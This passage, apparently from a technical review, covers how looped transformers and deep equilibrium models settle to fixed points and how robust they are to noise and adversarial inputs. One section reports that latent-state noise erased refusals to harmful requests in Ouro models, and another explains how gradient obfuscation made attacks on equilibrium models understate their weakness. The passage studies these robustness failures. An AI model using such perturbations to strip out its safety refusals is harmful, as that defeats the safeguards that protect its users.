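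Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Simply Stabilizing Looped Transformers via Fully Looped Architecture* that normalisation inside every layer did not stop this growth. The state of their 12-iteration language model kept growing, and training collapsed. They redesigned the loop so that the previous iteration's final state only helps each layer choose which information to use, and is no longer added to the residual connection. The new model trained stably with 12 iterations, but their aim was stable training, which does not require the state to settle.

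Yang and colleagues compared pre-norm with outer normalisation in a single looped layer trained to add four-digit numbers in four iterations. With pre-norm, the layer stayed accurate for somewhat more than four iterations, then failed as its state grew. With outer normalisation, the state stayed bounded, but accuracy fell sooner because the loop settled into states that gave wrong answers. Adding unlooped layers before and after the loop made little difference.

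Labovich found outer normalisation much more useful. The best looped model with it beat the best without it by 13 percentage points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess. The results probably differ because Labovich's models re-read their input, while the layer that Yang and colleagues tested is a carry loop. Making a carry loop settle can erase the information it needs to answer.

Outer normalisation keeps the state within bounds, and it can also make a loop settle by shrinking the differences between states. Suppose an update adds the input to 1.2 times the state, so that $J_z = 1.2$ and differences between states grow at each step. If normalisation then divides the result by 2, $J_z$ falls to 0.6 and the loop settles. Labovich checked this in trained sudoku models by recalculating the spectral radius at the same states without the normalisation's contribution, and found that the radius rose substantially.

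In this example, dividing by 2 also halves $J_x$, from 1 to 0.5, and the fixed point's sensitivity to the input becomes 0.5/(1 − 0.6) = 1.25. Few of the other designs act directly on both Jacobians. But normalisation divides by the spread of the numbers, so it enlarges differences when that spread is below one.

Where the input enters also matters. Labovich injected the input only into the layer's computation, so the previous state passed unchanged along the residual connection. With pre-norm, these models never reached a fixed point on sudoku. An unchanged residual connection contributes 1 to $J_z$, so the layer's computation has to subtract enough to bring the total below 1 without making the state overshoot.

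### Limiting how much of the state carries over

Movahedi and colleagues chose pre-norm and used weights to control the growth. Their loop multiplies the previous state by $\alpha$ and the input by $\beta$, then passes the sum through the block. The loop contracts if $\alpha\lambda < 1$, where $\lambda$ is the block's Lipschitz constant. They also set $\beta = 1 - \alpha r$, where $r$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on similar weights inside the block, so lowering $\alpha$ raises $\beta$.

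Suppose $\lambda = 2$ and $r = 0.5$. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.1 raises $\beta$ from 0.8 to 0.95, but the bound on input sensitivity, $\beta\lambda/(1-\alpha\lambda)$, falls from 8 to about 2.4. With $\alpha = 0$ the bound would still be 2, because an error in the input passes through the block at least once.

The resulting 7-million-parameter model solved 94.2 per cent of a set of very hard sudokus. It stops when its state has almost stopped changing, so it spends more iterations on harder puzzles. But training can adjust $\alpha$, so the finished model may not contract, and some inputs made it oscillate. When Viakhirev and colleagues rebuilt this design and trained it with their own procedure, it didn't settle and solved about 1 per cent of the harder sudokus. The different training may have hurt their version, but the result shows that the architecture alone does not ensure settling.

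Parcae limits the carried-over state more strictly. Each channel, meaning one of the numbers in a token's state, keeps a fraction

$$\bar{A} = \exp(-\Delta\,e^{s})$$

of its previous value, where $\Delta$ is positive and training adjusts $s$. This fraction is between 0 and 1 for any value of $s$. Buehlmaier trained a small variant of Parcae with and without the restriction. At the highest learning rate, the unrestricted fraction rose to 1.84 and the state reached a length of 9,570. The training loss hid the problem because a final normalisation rescaled the state before the output. The restricted fraction never exceeded 0.79.

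The restriction keeps the state bounded and guarantees that a fixed point exists, but Buehlmaier's random networks did not always reach one. Even a single slow channel can delay settling. One network settled in 168 iterations with a fraction of 0.5 in all 32 channels, but took 1,535 with one channel raised to 0.99.

### A sufficient condition can be stricter than necessary

A loop can settle without meeting a condition such as $\alpha\lambda < 1$. Buehlmaier gives the example of a loop with eight numbers in its state,

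$$z_{k+1} = 0.368\,z_k + \tanh(g\,W z_k + x),$$

where $W$ is a fixed random matrix and $g$ is a gain. The slope of tanh is at most 1, and $W$ stretches a difference by at most 5.39. Banach's theorem therefore guarantees convergence when 0.368 + 5.39$g$ < 1, which means a gain below 0.117. In practice, the loop settled at gains up to 0.25, and it wandered without settling at 0.30 and above.

The condition is too strict because it assumes that tanh has its maximum slope everywhere. Where the argument of tanh is 1, for example, the slope is only 0.42, so differences shrink much more than the bound assumes.

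The stricter condition limits how far an input error can move the fixed point. At a gain of 0.1, the update's Lipschitz constant is 0.907 in the state and at most 1 in the input, so the fixed point moves by at most about 11 times the size of the error. At a gain of 0.25, the condition fails and this bound no longer applies.

Buehlmaier found a similar gap in full transformer blocks with random weights. When every channel kept 30 per cent of its previous value, one iteration could enlarge a state error in the worst direction by a factor of 1.88 on average. But the spectral radius averaged 0.84 and was below one at every fixed point the loop reached, so small state errors eventually decayed.

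### Penalising the spectral radius

Yang and colleagues reduce the spectral radius by adding a penalty to the training loss. A language model's $J_z$ is too large to compute in full, but software can calculate its product with a vector efficiently. *Power iteration* repeatedly multiplies a random vector by $J_z$ and rescales it to length 1. The vector usually turns towards the direction of the largest eigenvalue, where $J_z$ stretches it by a factor equal to the spectral radius.

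Their method, STARS, uses one step of power iteration. It draws a random vector $v$, computes $v' = J_z v/\|J_z v\|$, and adds a penalty proportional to $\|J_z v'\|^2$. It also varies the number of loop iterations at random during training, so the penalty applies to many states along the loop's path. Earlier work on equilibrium models penalised the overall size of the Jacobian, which Yang and colleagues consider too restrictive.

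A single step can estimate the spectral radius poorly. For the earlier matrix with 0.5 on the diagonal and 10 above it, one step usually gives about 1, while the true value is 0.5. The overestimate may help, because it partly penalises temporary growth that the spectral radius doesn't measure. Yang and colleagues accept that estimates for individual examples are noisy, but argue that the estimates push training in the right direction on average.

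They fine-tuned Ouro on 400,000 maths problems with and without STARS. The models then solved these percentages of GSM8K:

| Iterations | Original Ouro | Ordinary fine-tuning | STARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| 4 | 75.2 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| 8 | 58.2 | 60.1 | 74.5 |

STARS reduced the loss between four and eight iterations from 20 points to 7.5. On the addition task, the penalised model stayed at 100 per cent accuracy however many iterations it ran.

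Both of these models are carry loops, so reducing $J_z$ weakens the effect of both the correct input and any error in it. This may not hurt addition, because its answers are discrete and the loop only has to converge to the right fixed point.

Yang and colleagues' claim that small perturbations decay exponentially applies to errors in the state near a fixed point. Their main experiments vary the number of iterations and do not test noisy or altered prompts.

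### Penalising movement at the last step

Viakhirev and colleagues penalise how far the state moves in the last loop iteration during training, $\|z_T - z_{T-1}\|$. A state that does not move is a fixed point, so this penalty trains the model to place its answer at a fixed point.

The researchers test whether a loop settles by measuring its *Lyapunov exponents*, which describe how quickly tiny differences between states grow or shrink. An exponent is the average logarithm of the growth factor per iteration, so a difference shrinks by about 6 per cent per iteration at −0.06 and grows by about 10.5 per cent at +0.10. They call a loop *settling* if its largest exponent is below −0.05, *drifting* if it is above 0.05, and *marginal* if it is in between.

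Their sudoku models trained for 16 iterations on puzzles with 20, 35 or 50 per cent of the cells empty. The researchers then tested them on emptier puzzles with up to 128 iterations, and accepted any valid completion. They used the same number of training iterations for a second task, which was to find the points in a network that are reachable from a starting point:

| | With the penalty | Without it |
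|---|---|---|
| Largest exponent on sudoku | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Harder sudokus solved, 16 iterations | 19% | 1% |
| Harder sudokus solved, best iteration count | 34% | 3% |
| Accuracy on harder networks, best iteration count | 92% | 97% |
| Largest loss of accuracy on networks by 128 iterations | 0 points | 37 points |

On sudoku, removing the penalty made the loop drift instead of settle, and the model lost nearly all of its success on harder puzzles. On the network task, the model without the penalty was at least as accurate at its best iteration count, but lost much of that accuracy when it ran for longer. Viakhirev and colleagues chose the best iteration count using the test puzzles, so those figures are slightly optimistic, but that can't explain a gap as large as the one on sudoku.

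By contrast, adding the penalty to a plain looped model raised its accuracy on binary additions with long chains of carried digits from 12 to 88 per cent, and extra iterations no longer made its results worse. But the penalty had no effect on EqR, a looped puzzle solver that already includes a similar one, and it prevented a deep equilibrium model from learning even its training examples.

Across their earlier experiments, 164 trained models learned their tasks, and 17 of these settled. None of the 17 lost more than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy with extra iterations, but 30 per cent of the marginal models and 22 per cent of the drifting ones lost more than 10 points. This supports the claim that settling protects a model from overthinking. The evidence that settling also helps models solve harder problems is weaker, because that pattern was not statistically reliable across all the tasks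 together.

Yang and colleagues had tried a similar penalty on the distance between successive states and found almost no benefit. Their models were carry loops, whose fixed points cannot vary smoothly with the input, while Viakhirev and colleagues used models that re-read the input. Penalising movement between earlier iterations may also discourage changes the model needs to reach its answer. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, but neither team tested the two explanations separately.

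The last-step penalty also failed on Huginn, where using it alone made the model give the same answer to every input. Viakhirev and colleagues had more success when they trained a small set of extra weights to keep Huginn's later states close to its state after eight iterations. Accuracy at copying a digit after 128 iterations rose from 0 to 100 per cent, but the model never exceeded its original best performance.

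They also report that none of 2,585 token trajectories in Huginn settled. Olszowiec and colleagues, however, found that nearly all tokens settled in loops that re-read the input, including Huginn's. The two teams probably used different criteria for when a state has settled.

### When more iterations cannot change the answer

Viakhirev and colleagues proved a condition under which extra iterations cannot change an answer. Let $\delta_k = \|z_{k+1} - z_k\|$ be the distance that the state moves in one iteration. The remaining path is the total distance it has yet to travel,

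$$R_k = \delta_k + \delta_{k+1} + \delta_{k+2} + \dots$$

If $R_k$ is smaller than the margin, the decoded answer stays the same from then on. By the triangle inequality, the state can never end up farther from its current position than the length of the path it travels.

The earlier loop, $z_{k+1} = 0.5\,z_k + 3$, can be paired with a decoder that outputs "yes" for any state above 5. After three iterations the state is 5.25, so the answer is "yes", but the condition does not yet hold because the margin is 0.25 and the remaining path to 6 is 0.75. After the fourth iteration the state is 5.625. The margin is now 0.625, which exceeds the remaining path of 0.375, so the answer can no longer change.

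An answer that has stayed the same for many iterations can still change. Suppose the answer is "yes" while the state is above 5. If the state starts at 6 and falls by 0.01 per iteration, the answer remains "yes" for about 100 iterations and then changes. A model that stops when its answer stops changing could therefore stop too early. Applying the proposition to a real model also requires assuming that the model's steps will keep shrinking after the last measured iteration.

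The proposition compares states within one run, where the input stays the same. If an error changes the input from 3 to 2.4, the loop settles at 4.8 and the answer becomes "no". The remaining path still shrinks to zero, so further iterations don't correct the wrong answer.

As in the earlier two-by-two example, a loop can settle even if single iterations enlarge some errors. The largest singular value of $J_z$, which is the largest factor by which one iteration can stretch a small state error, stayed near 5.6 in the sudoku models with or without the last-step penalty. Errors in random directions didn't grow, so a test that adds random noise to the state would miss this temporary growth. Viakhirev and colleagues argue that the loop computes through these few amplifying directions, and that suppressing them would harm it.

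### Averaging the output of a loop that does not settle

Inui and colleagues let the state keep changing and stabilise the output instead. Suppose a loop alternates between two states, and the decoder gives "yes" a score of 3 in one and −1 in the other. If the model answers "yes" only when the score is positive, its answer depends on when the loop stops. Averaging the scores over many iterations gives a score close to 1, so the answer settles on "yes".

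The theory behind this uses an *invariant measure*, which describes how often the loop's state is in each part of the latent space over the long run. Another iteration moves the state but leaves these frequencies unchanged. When these frequencies exist, the average output approaches a fixed value. A loop that reaches a fixed point is the special case in which the state eventually stays at one point.

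The researchers first kept EqR's loop unchanged and retrained only its decoder to use averages. On mazes where the state kept moving, the share of answers that changed during the last 64 iterations fell from 83.0 to 24.5 per cent, and the share that were steady and correct rose from 16.3 to 51.7 per cent. On sudoku, the share that changed fell from 96.4 to 16.9 per cent, but most of the newly steady answers were wrong.

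Training the whole model with averaging worked better. In one version, the state was still moving at the end of about half of the runs on both tasks. More than 97 per cent of the answers in those runs were still steady and correct, so the output can be stable and accurate even when the state has not settled.

Averaging should not be expected to remove an input error, because every state in the average comes from the same wrong input.

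### The input Jacobian remains largely free

The table lists the Jacobian that each design mainly affects and what its main experiments changed:

| Design | Main effect | What the experiments changed |
|---|---|---|
| Input injection (Labovich) | makes $J_x$ non-zero | puzzle difficulty and length |
| Outer normalisation (Labovich) | scales $J_z$ and $J_x$ | puzzle difficulty and length |
| Weighted state (Movahedi and colleagues) | limits $J_z$ | puzzle difficulty and length |
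| Restricted carry-over, as in Parcae (Buehlmaier) | limits part of $J_z$ | latent states, iteration count |
| Spectral-radius penalty (Yang and colleagues) | limits $J_z$ | iteration count |
| Last-step penalty (Viakhirev and colleagues) | limits $J_z$ indirectly | puzzle difficulty, iteration count |
| Averaged outputs (Inui and colleagues) | limits neither | maze size and layout, iteration count |

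None of these experiments added noise to an input while keeping the correct answer the same. A larger maze or a sudoku with fewer clues is a different problem, so solving it is not evidence of robustness to noise.

A loop can also meet these methods' criteria while remaining very sensitive to its input. The earlier one-number loop with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 100$ multiplies an input error by 200, but with an input of 1, its state moves by only about 0.003 in the sixteenth iteration, so a last-step penalty would be almost zero. A design could also penalise $J_x$ using the vector products that keep STARS's computation manageable, but none of the designs in the table does this.

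Stronger settling would probably only partly fix the problem in RD-VLA. In the one-number model, if the multiplier is 0.73, as roughly estimated earlier, repetition makes the final error about 3.7 times as large as the error from one pass. Reducing the multiplier to zero would remove that increase, but the error from the encoder and the single pass would remain, and iterating would no longer help.

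## What does a settled loop protect against?

A settled loop protects against errors in its latent state. If something knocks the state away from a stable fixed point, further iterations tend to restore the state, or at least the answer. They restore right and wrong answers equally well, and they offer no protection against an error that was in the input from the first iteration.

### Noise in the starting state

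Olszowiec and colleagues ran the broadest test of this protection in language models. They added Gaussian noise to the starting states of their eight looped models and compared the answers with noise-free ones. Noise of 4 means a random vector four times as long as the state itself. Simple text rules then sorted the answers into broken text, refusals, and fluent answers that stayed on topic. On adversarial and safety-related prompts, these percentages of answers were fluent and on topic:

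| Model | Loop | No noise | Noise 2 | Noise 4 | Noise 12 | Noise 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | carry | 75 | 51 | 1 | 1 | not run |
| Ouro-2.6B | carry | 79 | 70 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Parcae | re-read | 35 | not run | 34 | 35 | 29 |
| Huginn | re-read | 63 | not run | 54 | 53 | 63 |
| Rec-OLMo | re-read | 44 | not run | 45 | 45 | 44 |

Parcae and Rec-OLMo score low even without noise because they are base models, which often repeat a request instead of answering it. The re-read models gave broken, fluent and refusing answers at mostly the same rates as without noise, even when the noise was fifty times the length of the state. Huginn's rate of on-topic answers dipped at moderate noise but not at higher levels, so the strength of the noise doesn't explain the dip. Parcae's score fell a few points at the top of the noise range.

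The carry models deteriorated in stages. Up to noise of 1, the Ouro models changed their wording but still wrote fluent answers and refused about as often as before. LoopUS did so only up to 0.5. At noise of 2, Ouro-1.4B refused 25 per cent of safety requests, down from 73 per cent. Of the 73 answers Olszowiec and colleagues read in which a refusal had disappeared, only 12 followed the harmful request, while 24 answered a harmless misreading of it and 25 began to reason without reaching an answer. At noise of 4, every carry model produced broken text or fluent text on an unrelated subject, which the researchers call "prompt amnesia".

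Neither the number of iterations nor built-in smoothing predicted which models were robust. LoopUS runs for up to 20 iterations and has a gate that smooths its updates, yet it was as fragile as Ouro. Parcae ran for only 8 iterations and was nearly as robust as Huginn and Rec-OLMo, which ran for 16.

### Why the comparison is uneven

Noise in the starting state damages the prompt itself in a carry loop. A re-read loop already starts from a random vector, so the noise only replaces that vector with a longer one and leaves the prompt intact.

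The one-number loop $z_{k+1} = 0.5\,z_k + 3$ shows how easy this test is for a re-read loop. Starting it at 300 instead of 0 introduces an error fifty times its fixed point of 6, but the error shrinks to about 1.2 after 8 iterations and to less than 0.005 after 16. The error left after 8 iterations may be why Parcae was the re-read model whose performance dropped at the highest noise, although three models are too few to tell.

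Olszowiec and colleagues did not add noise to the encoded prompt that the loop re-reads at each iteration, so they did not test input perturbations. Their results are therefore compatible with RD-VLA's failure on noisy images.

It is also unclear how much of the prompt the noise reached. The paper's main text describes noise at only the last prompt position, but a formula in the appendix applies it to every position in the prompt. If the noise had damaged only the last position, later tokens could still have used the rest of the prompt through attention, and a complete loss of the prompt's information would be surprising. The collapse of the carry models therefore fits the appendix better.

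The researchers also tracked the distance between the noisy and clean runs inside the loop. By the last iteration, this distance had shrunk to 0.71 to 0.91 of its size after the first iteration in Rec-OLMo, 0.93 to 0.97 in Huginn and 0.97 to 0.98 in Parcae, but had grown nine- or tenfold in LoopUS. Olszowiec and colleagues conclude that re-read loops behave like fixed-point solvers, but a loop that erased the noise would bring the ratio of last to first distance close to zero. The ratios are probably high because they average over all generated tokens. Once the two runs choose different words, they are reading different text, and a loop should not erase that difference. Comparing the runs before their first different word would be a much better test of whether the loop contracts.

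### Path independence

A loop is *path independent* if, for a given input, it reaches the same long-run behaviour from any starting state. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) introduced this definition. The long-run behaviour is usually a fixed point, but it can also be a repeating cycle. The update $z_{k+1} = (z_k + 1)/2$ is path independent because it approaches 1 from any starting value. The update $z_{k+1} = z_k + 1$ is not, because its result depends on both the starting value and the number of iterations.

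To measure path independence in a trained network, Anil and colleagues run it on two inputs until both states settle. They then swap the states, so that each input restarts from the other's fixed point, and run the network again. The *asymptotic alignment score* is the average cosine similarity between the old and new fixed points for the same input. It is 1 if both new fixed points have the same direction as the old ones. The test is demanding because each restart begins from a plausible answer to a different problem.

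"Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation" predicted that path-independent networks would make better use of extra iterations on problems harder than those in training. Networks were trained on 32-bit strings and 9-by-9 mazes, then tested on strings of other lengths and on larger mazes. Path-independent networks generally kept improving with more iterations, while path-dependent ones got worse when run for more iterations than in training.

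Anil and colleagues also tried to change path independence directly. Training from random starting states, or with a random number of iterations, raised both the alignment score and accuracy on harder problems, while penalizing alignment lowered both. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between trained models, although each change could also have affected accuracy in some other way.

In one task, Anil and colleagues degraded the input. They trained the network on lightly blurred handwritten digits and tested it on heavily blurred ones. They report that path independence was associated with accuracy on this task too. But because the training images were also blurred, the network could have learned to undo blur, which is different from ignoring an unfamiliar error.

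Path independence is a drawback when the fixed point decodes to a wrong answer. If that is the loop's only fixed point for the input, the loop will give the wrong answer from every starting state.

### Wrong answers can be stable too

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a looped puzzle solver with about 27 million parameters that re-reads its puzzle as it runs. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) examined how its latent state moves on very hard sudokus, of which it solves 54.5 per cent, and found four patterns. In some runs, the state reached the solution within a few steps. In others, it stayed near a wrong answer for many steps and then jumped to the right one. In some failed runs, the state wandered or oscillated, and in others it settled at a fixed point with a wrong answer.

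For one puzzle, Ren and Liu started the loop from many states around a correct fixed point and a wrong one. Each run first moved towards the closer point. Runs that began nearer the correct point solved the puzzle in one or two steps, while the others stayed near the wrong point for a long time, sometimes permanently. The wrong answer broke few sudoku rules, and moving from it towards the right answer at first increased the number of repeated digits. Ren and Liu suggest that HRM may behave as if it were reducing these repetitions, but say it is too early to tell whether it really does.

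HRM's correct answers were not always stable either. On sudokus with one row or one cell missing, the model kept a correct answer only about 75 per cent of the time. It sometimes filled the gap and then changed the answer, and it failed some puzzles with a single empty cell. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed this instability and raised accuracy on the hard sudokus to 59.9 per cent.

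Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, measured how firmly a loop can hold a wrong answer. They studied a Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a smaller successor to HRM, on 4,320 sudokus that it still failed after a very large number of iterations. In 239 of these, the state had almost stopped moving. The researchers added 16 random perturbations to each of the 239 states at seven noise levels, then ran 64 more iterations. The table gives the results as percentages of trials, with noise as a fraction of the state's length:

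| Noise | Same wrong answer at the end | Right answer at any point | Return to the original latent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0 | 75.0 |
| 0.003 | 100 | 0 | 64.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 43.8 |
| 0.03 | 100 | 0 | 25.5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 16.8 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 0 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 6.8 |

Even noise as large as the state never changed the final answer. The latent state returned much less often, perhaps because it had moved to another point with the same answer, or because 64 iterations were too few. The median estimate of the spectral radius at these states was 0.919, and at that rate an error shrinks to about 0.4 per cent of its original size in 64 iterations. The criterion for a return required a far smaller error, so many of the states may still have been returning when the iterations ended.

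TRM's correct answers were just as resistant to noise. In a separate sample of puzzles where the model had settled on the correct answer, adding noise as large as the state left every answer correct, although only 3.2 per cent of the states returned to where they had been. An answer's resistance to noise is therefore not evidence that it is correct.

In 4,073 of TRM's 4,320 failures, the state had not settled and was still moving irregularly, yet noise of the same size led to a correct final answer in only 0.13 per cent of trials. A loop can thus keep producing a wrong answer without reaching a fixed point.

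### An input error before and after settling

Shi and colleagues also changed the puzzle by writing a digit into an empty cell of the model's input. They tried 16 wrong digits for each of 431 sudokus that TRM had solved and settled on, making 6,896 altered puzzles. The final answers were all correct when the loop continued from its settled state, but only 15.1 per cent were correct when it started afresh.

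A settled state can therefore protect an answer against a late input error, but it can also block a helpful correction. For the 239 settled failures, the researchers tried 602 correct digits. None led to a solution when the loop continued from the wrong state, but 73.9 per cent did when it started afresh.

This protection depends on the loop having several fixed points. If the update were a contraction for every input, the altered puzzle would have a single fixed point, and the loop would reach it whether it began from the old settled state or from a fresh start. A perfectly path-independent loop would therefore not resist late changes in its input.

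Noise in a camera image is normally present from the first iteration, so the fresh start is the closer comparison for a robot policy like RD-VLA. But a wrong digit is a more severe error than pixel noise. These sudokus have only one solution, so a wrong digit makes the puzzle impossible as written, and the model can succeed only by overriding that digit.

### Restarts and voting

If a loop has settled on a wrong answer, restarting it can work better than disturbing its current state. Shi and colleagues added random noise to TRM's starting state and to the states where it had settled on wrong answers. Only the noise at the start led to any correct solutions. In another test, noise became much less effective after only two iterations, so failures seem to be determined early in the loop.

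Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, trained a loop to make restarts more useful. Their model, EqR, starts from a random state during training and receives a little noise at every update. The random starts expose it to more of the latent space, and the noise is meant to keep it from settling too early in the wrong place. At test time, the user can run more iterations, more restarts, or both. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved:

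| Model | Iterations | Runs | Sudoku | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16 | 1 | 84.8 | 44.9 |
| With random starts | 16 | 1 | 86.0 | 68.6 |
| With random starts and noise (EqR) | 16 | 1 | 86.4 | 82.2 |
| EqR | 64 | 1 | 93.0 | 88.9 |
| EqR | 64 | 128 | 99.8 | 93.0 |

On sudoku, the training changes made little difference by themselves, and most of the improvement came from extra computation. The last row uses 512 times as many iterations per puzzle as the first three. On mazes, they mattered much more. Restarts improved the results, so EqR is not fully path independent. A loop that always reached the same answer would gain nothing from a second run.

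The advantage does not hold for every puzzle. When Shi and colleagues trained EqR on Tapa, a puzzle about shading cells, it solved 17.4 per cent of the puzzles, while an ordinary TRM solved 72.8 per cent. Restarts can't help if few or no starting states lead to the right answer.

Multiple runs also require a rule for choosing between their answers. EqR can select the run whose state moves least at the end. Suppose the update's Lipschitz constant in the latent state is $L < 1$ in the region around a fixed point $z^*$. Then

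$$\|z - z^*\| \le \frac{\|f(z, x) - z\|}{1 - L}.$$

In the one-number loop, a state of 5.25 moves by 0.375 in the next iteration. Dividing this by 0.5 gives 0.75, the state's exact distance from the fixed point of 6. A small movement therefore means the state is close to a fixed point. If that point decodes to the right answer and the distance is smaller than the margin, the current answer is right too. But Huang and colleagues stress that a small movement near a wrong fixed point is evidence only of convergence. Choosing the most settled run could be worse than a majority vote in the baseline model, but it matched or beat the vote with EqR's training.

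*C-VOTING* (Kubo, Kamiya and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the run in which the model is most confident, measured by the average probability of its preferred digit across all the empty cells. With 4,096 random starts, this rule solved 94.4 per cent of a set of hard sudokus. Voting by an energy function built into the same model had solved 89.5 per cent.

Confidence is useful only if it tends to be higher for right answers, and damage to the input can reverse this. When Olszowiec and colleagues added noise of 4 or more to the Ouro models, the average probability of the most likely next token rose from about 0.8 to about 0.9, even as the answers became useless. Kubo and colleagues tested their rule only on undamaged puzzles, so their results don't show whether it would avoid such false confidence.

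Ren and Liu ran HRM on several versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled, then took a majority vote among the runs that halted. Using nine relabelled versions raised accuracy from 54.5 to 73.2 per cent. Combining the vote with several training checkpoints and the easier training puzzles raised accuracy to 96.9 per cent. Relabelling doesn't change the problem, so a model that ignored irrelevant changes in its input would gain nothing from voting across relabelled versions. The gain is evidence that HRM's answers depend on which symbols stand for which digits.

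Shi and colleagues' search method also varies the input. It writes tentative digits into the puzzle, restarts the loop for each guess, and tries equivalent versions of the puzzle if the guesses fail. It solved 99.7 per cent of the hard sudokus without a solution checker during the search, compared with 98.8 per cent for EqR, and used far less computation.

These methods assume that the original puzzle is correct. If one of its clues were wrong, all 128 restarts would use the same wrong clue, and relabelling the digits would preserve the mistake. Pixel noise is different because an image contains redundant information, and fresh random changes to the image can partly cancel an attack's effect. In the CLIP-based defence discussed earlier, averaging over randomly altered copies of an attacked image helped far more than extra iterations did.

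## Have fixed-point networks resisted adversarial inputs?

Fixed-point networks have resisted adversarial inputs only when they had training or design features beyond settling to a fixed point. The longest-studied example is the deep equilibrium model (DEQ), whose output is the fixed point of one repeated layer. DEQs lose nearly all their accuracy on attacked photographs after ordinary training, but do about as well as conventional networks of the same size if they are trained on attacked photographs. Some early results looked much better because the attacks used incorrect gradients.

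### How a DEQ computes its output and gradient

A DEQ uses its input at every step and solves for a state with $z^* = f(z^*, x)$. It could find this state by running the loop, but it usually uses a faster solver such as Broyden's method, which estimates the fixed point from earlier steps. *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (Bai, Koltun and Kolter, 2021) points out that such solvers can reach fixed points that repeating the loop would move away from. For example, the earlier one-number loop with a multiplier of 1.1 moves away from its fixed point, but a solver can still find that point, so a DEQ need not be a contraction.

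Training requires the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the weights, and an attack requires its gradient with respect to the input. A DEQ gets both by differentiating the fixed-point equation, without storing the solver's steps. For the input,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z^*}\,(I - J_z)^{-1} J_x,$$

where the last two factors are the input sensitivity of a settled loop. Since $J_z$ is too large to invert, a second solver looks for the row vector $u$ that satisfies $u = uJ_z + \partial L/\partial z^*$, and the gradient is then $uJ_x$. This is exact only if both solvers have converged.

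An input error moves a DEQ's fixed point, as shown earlier. Researchers had expected DEQs to absorb small input changes because a stable fixed point attracts nearby states.

### The first attacks

Attacking a DEQ is slow because every step has to solve for a new fixed point and a new gradient. *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks* (Gurumurthy, Bai and colleagues, 2021) sped this up by updating the latent state, the vector $u$ and the attacked image together. On MNIST digits, this joint attack took 1.4 seconds per image, compared with 4.4 seconds for PGD.

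They tested DEQs on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacks could change an image by a Euclidean length of at most 1, which for a CIFAR-10 photograph is typically about 4.6/255 per pixel value. Some of the models had *adversarial training*, which generates attacks during training and teaches the model to classify the attacked images correctly. The table gives the percentage of images that each model classified correctly:

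| Data and training | Clean | PGD | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 78.5 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 54.9 | 37.4 | 36.2 |
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.5 | 80.1 | 65.9 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.2 | 96.5 | 95.7 |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 model computed a fixed point like the others, yet it failed almost completely under attack. Adversarial training made it much more robust but lowered its accuracy on clean photographs by 24 points. The MNIST results also suggest that PGD may overstate robustness, because it missed many errors that the joint attack found.

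### A model that scored 80 per cent and 6 per cent

Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, showed how misleading the standard attack could be. They gave a DEQ with 10 million parameters adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 per pixel value. The forward solver ran for 8 iterations and the gradient solver for 7. Its accuracy depended enormously on the attack:

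| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.24% |
| PGD, 10 steps, fixed-point gradient | 79.97% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, fixed-point gradient | 80.10% |
| PGD, 10 steps, unrolled gradient | 37.07% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, unrolled gradient | 36.39% |
| Square | 5.95% |

The unrolled gradient comes from running a few extra updates after the solver stops and differentiating through them. Square tries random changes to the image and keeps those that make the model's output worse, without using gradients.

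A PGD attack using the fixed-point gradient made the photographs slightly easier to classify. The forward solver had not converged. One more update would have changed the state vector by more than three quarters of its length. The gradient formula assumes a fixed point, so it didn't give the correct gradient for what the model was computing.

The fixed-point formula can give a slope with the wrong sign. In the one-number loop $z_{k+1} = -1.2\,z_k + x$, starting from 0, the state after eight iterations has a slope of about −1.5 in the input, but the formula gives the earlier gain of about 0.45. An attacker who followed the formula would push the input in the wrong direction, and a thousand attack steps would do no better than ten.

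This problem is called *gradient obfuscation*, or gradient masking. A model appears robust because the attack uses poor gradients, even though damaging inputs exist nearby. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that many published defences had this problem.

Adversarial training uses the same gradients, so this DEQ had been trained on attacks that barely lowered its accuracy. With 18 forward and 20 backward iterations, the solver converged, and the model scored about 40 per cent under PGD with either gradient and 47 per cent under Square. Training with the unrolled gradient also made the solver converge, even with the original 8 and 7 iterations. That model scored 42.7 per cent under PGD and 45.3 per cent under Square. Convergence therefore seems to have made the models more robust by making adversarial training work properly.

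Without adversarial training, a DEQ had almost no resistance to PGD attacks. Yang, Pang and Liu also trained one in the ordinary way and read out its answer after each solver iteration. Its accuracy on clean photographs rose from 38.8 per cent after the first iteration to 92.5 per cent after the eighth. Under PGD, its accuracy was 2 per cent after the first iteration and zero after every later one.

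### Attacks and defences on intermediate states

A DEQ's intermediate states have the same shape as its final state, so the decoder can read an answer from any of them. This suggests a defence in which the model stops early, at whichever state did best under attack in a validation test. Yang, Pang and Liu compared this early state with the final state in models trained with different solver limits. These are the accuracies under PGD aimed at the final state:

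| Iterations, forward and backward | Final state | Best intermediate state |
|---|---|---|
| 18 and 20 | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| 30 and 30 | 37.1% | 62.7% |
| 50 and 50 | 36.7% | 73.9% |

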